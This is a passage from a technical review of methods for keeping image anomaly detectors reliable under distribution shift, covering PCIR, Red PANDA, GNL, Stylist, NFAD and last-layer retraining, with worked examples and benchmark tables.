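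A detector's training data contain only normal samples, so PCIR imposes the condition for W = 0:

Ω = Σ MMD( p(Z | W = 0, E = e), p(Z | W = 0, E = e′) ), summed over pairs of different environments e and e′.

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The detector minimises its ordinary loss plus Ω times a weight.

Computing Ω requires knowing which environment each sample came from, but not what the sample shows. This is its practical advantage over IRM and LISA, which both need labels for a pretraining task.

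Independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariant features. If brightness has the same distribution at both training hospitals, the penalty does not suppress a feature that records it. The detector may then flag every slide from a third hospital whose slides are much darker.

### Maximum mean discrepancy in numbers

MMD relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two samples have identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* gives its square as the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them, a 2021 formulation that reads

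MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other.

In a one-feature example with the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at hospital A and equally likely to be 2 or 3 at hospital B. The average similarity is 0.80 within each hospital but only 0.22 between them, so MMD² is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22, or about 1.16. If hospital B's values were also 0 or 1, all three averages would be 0.80 and MMD² would be zero.

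MMD also detects differences that a comparison of means misses. If the feature is −1 or 1 at hospital A and always 0 at hospital B, both means are 0, but MMD² is about 0.35. With a Gaussian kernel like this one, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Carvalho and colleagues chose MMD over the Wasserstein distance, which takes more computation, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be unstable for the kind of data detectors train on.

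The penalty can also apply to content. Suppose a feature correctly records which of two healthy tissue types a slide shows, as 0 or 1. If the types are equally common at one hospital but split 90 to 10 at the other, the feature's MMD² is about 0.13, compared with zero for a constant feature. PCIR therefore pushes the encoder to discard the tissue type. The causal graph rules this out by assuming that normal content has the same distribution everywhere, but Carvalho and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in their patients' ages and other illnesses.

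### Why "partial" is a real limit

PCIR aligns normal samples across environments but doesn't constrain anomalies. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is enough when being an anomaly doesn't affect a sample's style. If the normal images show one digit on various background colours, an encoder that learns to ignore the colour behind that digit will probably ignore it behind other digits too.

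The invariance penalty may not be enough when content and style interact. Suppose a feature is 0 for healthy tissue at both hospitals. For tumours it is 2 at hospital A but 0 at hospital B, where a different stain hides the relevant structure. The penalty is zero because the healthy slides match, yet the feature can't detect a tumour at hospital B. Preventing this would require examples of tumours, or convincing substitutes for them.

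### Gains and costs

Carvalho and colleagues tested six deep detectors with and without PCIR. The table gives each detector's AUROC without PCIR, then with it, on in-distribution ("in") and out-of-distribution ("shifted") data. The Camelyon17 scores are averages over three training hospitals ("in") and two unseen ones ("shifted"). The shifted Fashion-MNIST images have all four style changes.

| Detector | Waterbirds, in | Waterbirds, shifted | Camelyon17, in | Camelyon17, shifted | Fashion-MNIST, in | Fashion-MNIST, shifted |
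|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.699 / 0.724 | 0.630 / 0.698 | 0.836 / 0.845 | 0.753 / 0.771 | 0.752 / 0.733 | 0.516 / 0.546 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.673 / 0.734 | 0.617 / 0.723 | 0.826 / 0.841 | 0.709 / 0.715 | 0.737 / 0.740 | 0.543 / 0.564 |
| CFA | 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.705 / 0.759 | 0.668 / 0.665 | 0.601 / 0.603 | – | – |
| MeanShift | 0.683 / 0.731 | 0.629 / 0.726 | 0.721 / 0.765 | 0.715 / 0.739 | 0.751 / 0.764 | 0.643 / 0.703 |
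| CSI | 0.671 / 0.692 | 0.626 / 0.674 | 0.601 / 0.638 | 0.556 / 0.618 | 0.691 / 0.681 | 0.542 / 0.599 |
| Red PANDA | 0.732 / 0.742 | 0.691 / 0.721 | 0.715 / 0.770 | 0.696 / 0.761 | 0.729 / 0.715 | 0.614 / 0.642 |

The results are best on Waterbirds, where one kind of bird is normal and the other is the anomaly. PCIR raises every score and shrinks the average drop under shift from 0.052 to 0.018. Reverse Distillation gains the most, 0.061 in-distribution and 0.106 under shift.

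The shift on Waterbirds is mild, however, because about 5% of the normal training images already show birds on water, the only background used in the shifted test. PCIR therefore has labelled examples of the style it will face. The gain may also come partly from sampling. A random batch of 32 images has about a 50% chance of containing fewer than two birds on water, and the usual unbiased estimate of MMD, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), needs at least two samples from each distribution. If the batches for PCIR included more birds on water, the detector also saw more of the rare background. The published comparison doesn't include a detector trained on balanced batches without the penalty, which would separate the two effects.

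Camelyon17 is a harder test because two of the hospitals are absent from training. CSI and Red PANDA gain about 0.06 there and MeanShift gains 0.024, while CFA's score barely changes at any hospital. MeanShift improves at all five hospitals, by 0.008 to 0.058.

The table may have the third and fourth hospitals swapped for MeanShift, CSI and Red PANDA. Without PCIR, all three detectors score higher at the fourth hospital, which is supposed to be new, than at the third, which is supposed to be in their training data. When Carvalho and colleagues trained on only the first two hospitals, the order was reversed. If the hospitals are swapped, MeanShift's gain under shift is about 0.05 instead of 0.024, but PCIR helps all three detectors either way.

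On Fashion-MNIST, PCIR raises the shifted average by 0.039, which is only a quarter of what the detectors lose under the four style changes. MeanShift benefits most, while STFPM and Reverse Distillation remain close to chance. In-distribution, STFPM, CSI and Red PANDA drop by 0.010 to 0.019, though only STFPM's drop exceeds the reported error margins.

### Why in-distribution scores often rise

Carvalho and colleagues were surprised that PCIR improved most detectors in-distribution. They suggest that features without style are less affected by noise and by which samples happen to be in the training set.

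For example, suppose anomalies score 1 higher than normal samples on average, and content and style each add random variation with variance 1 to every score. The AUROC is then 0.69. Removing the style variation raises it to 0.76, even though the test images come from the training environments.

The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Backgrounds vary within each Waterbirds environment and slides vary within each Camelyon17 environment, so there is style variation to remove. Fashion-MNIST's in-distribution images all have the same style settings, and its average score falls slightly, from 0.732 to 0.727. Tuning PCIR's weight might account for a little of the gain on the other datasets.

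The weight matters because an encoder can satisfy PCIR by giving every image the same features. Performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, on both altered MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the reason with MeanShift's features for the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours. With no penalty, the features separate both the colours and the digits. At a weight of 5, the colours overlap but the digits remain distinct. At 150, the digits overlap too.

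They also report that detectors without PCIR did worse than those with a weight of only 0.001. This gap is hard to attribute to invariance, because MMD is at most about 1.4 with a kernel that never exceeds 1, so each pair of environments adds at most 0.0014 to the loss. Unless the detector's own loss is also tiny, a difference in sampling or ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely cause.

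### Red PANDA: contrast within each environment

*Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022), one of the six detectors, already had its own way of using environment labels. It addresses a problem that more data may not fix. If all the taxi drivers in the training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men, a detector may flag a woman who is driving a bus properly. Red PANDA lets the user name a "nuisance" attribute to ignore, such as the driver's gender, without specifying what an anomaly looks like.

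It trains an ImageNet encoder with three terms:

- A contrastive term pushes apart the features of images that share the same nuisance label. This spreads each group over the whole feature space, so the groups tend to end up with the same distribution.
- An augmentation term pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image.
- A reconstruction term trains a second network to rebuild the image from its features and its nuisance label. The features don't need to record the nuisance, because the label supplies it, but they have to retain everything else.

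A nearest-neighbour detector then scores new images. Red PANDA uses its reconstruction term explicitly to preserve information, whereas PCIR relies on the detector's ordinary loss to do this.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on images in which some normal combinations of object and nuisance are missing from training, such as a particular toy seen from a particular angle. The table gives two AUROCs for each detector, the first for anomalies against all normal test images and the second against only the normal combinations missing from training.

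| Dataset and nuisance | Nearest neighbours, no training | MeanShift | Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, viewing angle | 0.946 / 0.916 | 0.943 / 0.917 | 0.985 / 0.980 |
| SmallNORB, viewing angle | 0.908 / 0.768 | 0.948 / 0.811 | 0.953 / 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes, photo or sketch | 0.500 / 0.455 | 0.486 / 0.386 | 0.781 / 0.719 |

Red PANDA is much better at telling anomalies from unfamiliar normal images. Cohen and colleagues don't report an in-distribution score, but one can estimate it because the first figure is a weighted average over familiar and unfamiliar normal images. If about 13% of SmallNORB's normal test images are unfamiliar combinations, as the dataset's design suggests, MeanShift scores about 0.97 on the familiar ones and Red PANDA about 0.95. Removing the nuisance would then lower the in-distribution score by 0.01 to 0.02 and raise the score on unfamiliar combinations by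 0.13.

The labels may be easier to get than critics suppose. CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, labelled the shoe pictures as photos or sketches with 99.97% accuracy. But photos and sketches are unusually easy to tell apart, and Cohen and colleagues warn that this kind of method works less well outside synthetic or curated data. They also expect it to fail if the groups have very different content. PCIR has the same weakness when hospitals differ in their mix of healthy tissue.

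### Altered copies instead of environment labels

In 2023, Cao and colleagues proposed distribution-invariant normality learning, which needs no environment labels because it creates its own changes in style. The method is part of their detector GNL and extends Reverse Distillation. It makes two altered copies of each normal image, avoiding changes such as shearing that could turn a normal object into a defective one. Two extra loss terms then penalise differences between the original and the copies, one in the compressed features and one at the end of the student network.

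GNL also adjusts each test image by moving its early features towards those of a randomly chosen normal training image, while preserving the order of the test features. If the test features are 5, 9 and 7 and the training features are 1, 2 and 3, averaging the values of equal rank gives 3, 6 and 4.5.

The table gives AUROC in-distribution and then averaged over the shifted test sets.

| Dataset and shift | Reverse Distillation | GNL |
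|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, four image corruptions | 0.986 / 0.949 | 0.980 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, four image corruptions | 0.846 / 0.667 | 0.823 / 0.674 |
| MNIST, coloured patches | 0.989 / 0.581 | 0.969 / 0.709 |
| PACS, photographs to art, cartoons and sketches | 0.815 / 0.588 | 0.877 / 0.653 |

GNL improves scores under shift on all four datasets, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10. In-distribution, it loses up to 0.023 on three of them and improves on PACS. When Cao and colleagues tested its two parts separately on PACS, the loss terms raised the in-distribution score from 0.815 to 0.857, while adjusting the test images lowered it slightly. Each part alone raised the average score under shift by between 0.02 and 0.03.

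*Filter or Compensate* (AAAI 2025) found that the teacher and student in GNL were misaligned. If a new style changes the teacher's features for a normal image from (1, 0) to (1, 1) while the student still outputs (1, 0), their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71, even though the object has no defect.

The proposed remedy, FiCo, has two modules. One compensates for the style-specific information the student lacks, so it can match the teacher again. The other filters out abnormal information, so the student still fails to reproduce the teacher's features on anomalies. *Filter or Compensate* reports better results than all existing methods on three benchmarks, and better in-distribution results than other detectors based on Reverse Distillation.

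The same misalignment could limit PCIR, which can make a student's features invariant but can't change a frozen teacher. This would explain why Reverse Distillation gained only 0.006 under shift on Camelyon17, while detectors that train the encoder itself gained more. Misalignment can't be the full explanation, though, because it doesn't account for the gain of 0.106 on Waterbirds.

### Inventing the missing anomalies

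Mirzaei and colleagues create synthetic anomalies to fill the gap that makes PCIR partial. They use a pretrained network to find the part of a normal image that matters most for recognising it, and check that this part stays the same after a mild change such as a colour shift. They then distort a region there, covering 20% to 50% of the image, for example by rotating or warping it. The distorted image keeps the style of a normal image but has different content.

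The detector is a teacher–student pair. The teacher is a frozen pretrained encoder with one trainable layer that learns to separate normal images from the manufactured anomalies. The student learns to match the teacher on normal images and to differ from it on the anomalies. Slight changes to both kinds of image discourage either network from relying on style. The method uses no environment labels.

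The table gives AUROC in the original style and then in the new one. The average covers all twelve dataset pairs Mirzaei and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Average | Camelyon17 | Waterbirds | Fashion-MNIST | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Distillation | 0.783 / 0.576 | 0.600 / 0.563 | 0.559 / 0.536 | 0.782 / 0.640 | 0.985 / 0.568 |
| GNL | 0.779 / 0.582 | 0.653 / 0.607 | 0.571 / 0.539 | 0.755 / 0.641 | 0.965 / 0.540 |
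| Red PANDA, with labels | 0.780 / 0.637 | 0.680 / 0.659 | 0.768 / 0.724 | 0.852 / 0.710 | 0.765 / 0.590 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | 0.883 / 0.766 | 0.750 / 0.724 | 0.765 / 0.740 | 0.921 / 0.787 | 0.942 / 0.876 |

GNL performs about as well as Reverse Distillation here, although it was clearly better in its own paper. The two papers tested different shifts, which explains at least part of the discrepancy. Cao and colleagues corrupted the MVTec images with blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast, whereas Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the background behind each object and added a border to the textures. Training on altered copies evidently protects a detector only against changes that resemble the alterations.

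The manufactured anomalies account for much of the new method's success. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained with light changes alone, the shifted score was 0.543 on MVTec AD and 0.542 on brain scans, compared with 0.876 and 0.790 for the full method. Distorting random regions instead of the important ones gave 0.780 on MVTec AD. That dataset suits the method especially well because the method distorts the object, while the shift mostly affects the background. Textures suit it less well because they have no obvious central region. Real anomalies may also look nothing like the manufactured ones.

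Environment labels can still help. On altered MNIST digits, Red PANDA, which uses them, scored 0.768 under shift, compared with 0.738 for the new method, though it scored ten points lower than the new method on digits in the original style.

Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test PCIR, and comparing scores across the two papers would be misleading. Both trained on three Camelyon17 hospitals and tested on the other two, yet unmodified Reverse Distillation scored 0.826 in-distribution and 0.709 under shift for Carvalho and colleagues, but only 0.600 and 0.563 for Mirzaei and colleagues. These differences between the papers are far larger than any improvement from PCIR on the same dataset.

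## Removing environment-dependent features from a frozen encoder

After their experiment with IRM and LISA encoders, Smeu and colleagues stopped pretraining their own encoders. Their next method, Stylist, freezes a large general-purpose encoder, discards the features that vary most between environments, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. Like PCIR, Stylist needs environment labels but no class labels, and it doesn't train a network. It usually improves detection under shift, but switching encoders often makes a bigger difference.

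### How Stylist ranks features

Smeu and colleagues presented Stylist at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Run the normal training images through the encoder and make a histogram of each feature's values in each environment.
2. For each feature, measure the Wasserstein distance between the histograms of every pair of environments, and average these distances to get the feature's score.
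3. Remove the features with the highest scores and fit the detector to the rest.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between values in the same position after both samples are sorted. The table shows three features for two images from each of three landscapes.

| Feature | Forest | Field | Farm | Forest–field | Forest–farm | Field–farm | Score |
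|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 1, 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Stylist removes feature B first. Feature C comes next, even though its mean is 4 in every landscape, because its spread differs.

The method assumes that the encoder captures both content and style, and that style varies more between environments than content does. Like PCIR, it may remove features that encode content if environments differ in their mix of normal samples.

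Stylist also scores each feature separately. Suppose two features each take the values −1 and 1 equally often at both hospitals, but are always equal at hospital A and always opposite at hospital B. Each feature scores zero, even though the two together identify the hospital perfectly.

To check Stylist's ranking, Smeu and colleagues extracted features separately from objects and from their backgrounds, then joined them into one vector. The top 40% of the ranking consisted entirely of background features. Real encoders rarely separate the two so neatly. *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method by training a classifier to identify the landscape from an encoder's ordinary features. The top 15% of the ranking gave almost the same accuracy as all the features, while a random selection needed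 half of the features to do so. But if a random half is enough to identify the landscape, style must be spread over many features, and some of it probably remains after the top-ranked ones are removed.

### Filtering features or changing the encoder

Smeu and colleagues tested Stylist on three datasets, treating many classes together as normal and others as anomalies:

- fMoW contains the same kind of satellite images as the FMoW classification task. Training uses images from Europe, America, Asia and Africa, and testing uses images from Australia.
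- DomainNet contains pictures of everyday objects. Training uses photographs, paintings, clip art and infographics, and testing uses sketches and quick drawings.
- COCOShift contains objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto landscapes. Food is normal, while electronics and kitchenware are anomalies. Training uses five kinds of landscape and testing uses four others.

COCOShift lets researchers control how strongly the normal class is tied to particular landscapes. In the balanced version, each training landscape has about 1,400 normal images. In COCOShift95, farms and mountains have about 1,400 each, but forests, fields and rocks have about 70.

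The table gives the AUROC (×100) of a nearest-neighbour detector, first with all features and then with the best fraction of them. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2 on images paired with text.

| Encoder | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.0 / 60.3 | 50.6 / 50.8 | 79.8 / 85.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9 / 65.6 | 51.1 / 51.1 | 78.9 / 82.6 |
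| CLIP | 54.3 / 55.5 | 60.8 / 61.5 | 94.5 / 94.9 |
| ALIGN | 54.6 / 56.2 | 60.6 / 60.8 | 89.6 / 89.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 58.6 / 59.1 | 65.1 / 65.8 | 96.7 / 96.8 |

On COCOShift95, filtering adds 5.3 points with ResNet-18 and 0.4 with CLIP. Replacing ResNet-18 with CLIP adds 14.7 points without any filtering, but the dataset is biased towards CLIP. Smeu and colleagues kept only the composite images in which CLIP recognised the object, which removed the ones it would have found hardest. DomainNet wasn't built this way, and changing the encoder still helps far more than filtering does. BLIP-2 leads ResNet-18 by 14.5 points there, while filtering never adds more than 0.8.

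The order changes on fMoW, where CLIP scores 4.7 points below ResNet-18 and 7.6 below ResNet-34. Filtering adds 3.7 points to ResNet-34's score, making the two together the best combination on that dataset. A user therefore can't assume that a larger or newer encoder will detect anomalies better. The low scores on fMoW may also be partly due to its random division into normal and novel classes. Airports are normal but airport hangars are novel, and hospitals are normal but office buildings are novel, though such places can look much alike from above.

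Results also depend on the detector. The largest gain in the paper, 8.0 points, was on fMoW with a nearest-neighbour detector that first scales every feature vector to the same length. Filtering raised its AUROC from below chance (41.9) to about chance (49.9). On COCOShift95, scaling alone raised the ResNet-18 score from 79.8 to 86.2. That gain was larger than Stylist's, and removing features afterwards didn't add to it.

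### How much the environment labels contribute

These figures are for whichever fraction of features scored best. Keeping all the features was one of the options, so filtering could not score below the baseline, and trying many fractions makes a lucky result more likely. Smeu and colleagues therefore tested choosing the fraction on validation images from the training environments. On COCOShift, this lowered performance by at most 0.25 points with ResNet-18 and not at all with CLIP. The test covers only COCOShift, and choosing the fraction this way still requires labelled anomalies.

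Smeu and colleagues also compared Stylist with other ways of ranking features. The table gives the AUROC on COCOShift with ResNet-18, again with the best fraction for each method.

| Ranking method | Uses environment labels | Balanced | COCOShift75 | COCOShift95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | – | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Stylist | Yes | 83.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Mutual information with the environment | Yes | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
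| PCA loadings | No | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Dispersion | No | 84.1 | 83.0 | 82.2 |

Features can be ranked by their PCA loadings, which measure how much each feature contributes to the main directions of variation in the data. This ranking uses no environment labels. It gains 3.9 points on COCOShift95, compared with 5.3 for Stylist, and does better than Stylist on the balanced version. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from sensibly reducing the number of features, and environment labels add something only when the normal images are concentrated in a few environments.

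Even then, the concentration does little harm. Without filtering, the AUROC falls by 1.1 points between the balanced version and COCOShift95. Stylist's score rises over the same range, but in an experiment with the 2023 version of the method, ranking features on strongly correlated data hurt detection more than fitting the detector to such data did. The two experiments used different versions of COCOShift and partly different detectors, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

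How much in-distribution performance suffers is also uncertain. Smeu and colleagues plot results for new images with the training landscapes, but their tables give exact scores only for images with unfamiliar landscapes.

### NFAD removes directions

Stylist can only keep or drop whole features. NFAD, which Cao and colleagues published in August 2026, removes directions in the feature space, which can combine many features. (They are a different group from the one that developed GNL.) NFAD needs no environment labels because it creates its own changes in style:

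1. Train a student–teacher detector on normal images, with a frozen encoder, usually DINOv3, as the teacher. The residual is the difference between the two networks' features for each patch of an image.
2. Alter normal images in ways that leave the object intact, by changing the lighting, contrast or colour, or by filling the background with a plain colour or noise.
3. Measure how each alteration moves the encoder's features. Both images show the same object, so the movement mostly reflects the alteration.
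4. Find the 16 directions with the most movement for lighting and colour, and another 16 for backgrounds. Together they span the "nuisance subspace", which has 32 of the feature space's 768 dimensions.
5. At test time, remove the part of both networks' features that lies in this subspace, and compare what remains.

If the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the last step changes a residual r to

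r′ = r − VVᵀr.

Suppose brighter light shifts an encoder's two features by the same amount, so the nuisance direction is (1, 1)/√2. A normal part under new lighting has a residual of (2, 2), and a defect has a residual of (3, 1). These residuals have similar lengths, 2.83 and 3.16, so the two parts are hard to tell apart. Projecting out the nuisance direction leaves residuals of (0, 0) and (1, −1), with lengths of 0 and 1.41. Dropping either feature, as Stylist would, leaves the normal part with a residual of 2.

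The defect in this example also loses more than half its length, and real defects lose a lot too. On the engine-blade photographs of AeBAD-S, the nuisance subspace contains 42% of the squared residual for both defective and normal patches, compared with about 4% for a random subspace of the same size. Cao and colleagues argue that detection still works because the residuals of both kinds of patch shrink by similar proportions, while those of images with a large shift shrink more.

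Their measurements partly support this. Before the projection, residuals on normal patches were 23% larger with a new background than without a shift, and 20% larger with new lighting. After the projection, the increases were 10% and 16%. With a new viewpoint, the increase was 10% both before and after, as one would expect, because none of the alterations imitates a change of viewpoint.

When locating defects, NFAD removes fewer nuisance directions. It keeps those that vary mostly within an image because they are more likely to carry evidence of a small local defect.

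### Gains across eight encoders

Cao and colleagues ran NFAD with eight encoders on AeBAD-S. The table gives the AUROC with and without the projection.

| Encoder | Without projection | With projection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 55.2 | 73.6 | 18.4 |
| DeiT | 57.8 | 67.6 | 9.7 |
| BEiTv2 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 11.7 |
| DINOv2 | 63.0 | 83.1 | 20.1 |
| CLIP | 72.5 | 82.2 | 9.7 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
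| DINOv2 with registers | 85.1 | 91.2 | 6.1 |
| DINOv3 | 86.7 | 91.0 | 4.3 |

The average gain is 10.04 points, ranging from 0.34 on DINO to 20.05 on DINOv2. Cao and colleagues attribute the small gain on DINO to its already saturated score, but two encoders that started higher gained far more. The choice of encoder again matters more than the filter, since scores without projection differ by more than 31 points across encoders.

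Adding the projection to existing detectors gives much smaller gains. RD4AD gained at most 1.8 points and PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector, at most 1.5. PatchCore fell below its original score when the projection removed too many directions. UniAD, which handles all object types with one model, dropped from 56.0 to as low as 51.9.

As with Stylist and PCA loadings, most of the gain comes from a general reduction of the features, and little comes from the specially altered copies. With DINOv3, projecting out a subspace based on the ordinary variance of the features raised the AUROC from 86.7 to 90.5, and estimating the subspace from altered copies added another 0.5. The published 91.0 is the best of five training runs, which averaged 90.8.

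NFAD also improved detection under some changes it hadn't imitated. On photographs from VisA, another industrial collection, it gained 4.5 points under strong random noise but only 1.4 under a strong change in brightness. Under the strongest change in contrast, the AUROC rose from 71.0 to 75.6, still far below the 98.8 on unaltered images.

### The claim of no cost without a shift

Cao and colleagues conclude that the projection does not measurably worsen detection when there is no shift. With the projection, AUROC rose from 98.3 to 99.0 on MVTec AD and from 98.2 to 98.9 on VisA. In their corruption test, however, AUROC on unaltered VisA images was 98.8 both with and without the projection. That discrepancy makes the gain on VisA doubtful, but neither result shows a loss.

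However, both collections are easy for this detector. An obvious defect can lose 40% of its squared residual and still stand out. The unshifted images in AeBAD-S would be a stricter test, because NFAD's score on them is much lower. On those images, the ratio of typical residuals in defective patches to those in normal patches fell slightly, from 2.11 to 2.01, but the paper doesn't report AUROC without projection for them alone.

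The same gap affects the gains in the table of encoders. Each score averages over the unshifted images and three kinds of shift, so part of the gain may be unrelated to robustness. The evidence better supports the claim that performance doesn't drop on easy images than the claim that it doesn't drop at all.

### Robustness from the last layer

Stylist and NFAD assume that an ordinary encoder already captures the relevant content, and research on classifiers supports this. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained networks by ERM on several domains, froze the features, and retrained only the last layer, adding images from the test domain. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually about as high as when they included the test domain in training the whole network. The ERM features therefore contained most of what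 the classifier needed in the new domain.

A real user may have no labelled images from the new domain, so Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method called DARE that adjusts the features of each training environment. If an environment's features have mean μₑ and covariance Σₑ, the adjusted features are

Σₑ^(−1/2)(x − μₑ).

DARE adjusts the features in each environment to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. If a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 at one camera, and mean 30 and standard deviation 6 at another, a value of 12 at the first and a value of 36 at the second both become 1. DARE then trains one linear classifier on the adjusted features. For a new environment, it estimates the covariance adjustment by averaging those from the training environments. It doesn't need the new environment's mean, because it constrains the classifier to give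 every class the same probability at each training environment's mean.

The table compares DARE with other ways of training a linear classifier on the same frozen ERM features. It gives accuracy in percent, averaged over each dataset's test domains. Reweighted ERM reduces the influence of large training domains.

| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
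| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

With the encoder frozen, IRM no longer does badly on DomainNet, where it scored 5 to 10 points below ERM on some domains when used to train the whole network. But it stays within half a point of reweighted ERM on every dataset, so its small advantage over ordinary ERM may come from balancing the domains. These results are discouraging for IRM pretraining because IRM seems to hurt performance most when it changes the encoder.

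Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a similar conclusion on data with strong shortcuts. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied heavily on the background.

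They then retrained only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent. The averages approximate in-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.1 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 46.9 | 92.1 / 55.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 87.2 / 70.1 |

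Retraining loses 4 to 5 points in-distribution and gains 15 to 41 on the worst group, but it is limited by the information in the features. Kirichenko and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the features contained much less information about the vehicle.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traces the improvement to group balance. The paper varied the balance of groups in both training stages and found that retraining helped substantially only when the images used to retrain the last layer were better balanced than those used to train the encoder. This matches the finding that much of LISA's benefit comes from resampling.

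Hill and colleagues also looked for neural collapse, in which a network gives all training images of a class nearly the same features. They found no strong evidence of it, even after training more than three times as long as usual. Such a collapse would erase details that anomaly detectors need.

A detector can't simply copy last-layer retraining, because normal images alone provide no labels for learning how much to weight each feature. Stylist and NFAD only partly make up for this by removing what varies with the environment or with artificial changes in style. The classifier studies also tested only whether features were sufficient to recognise classes the network was trained on, not whether they could reveal unfamiliar ones.
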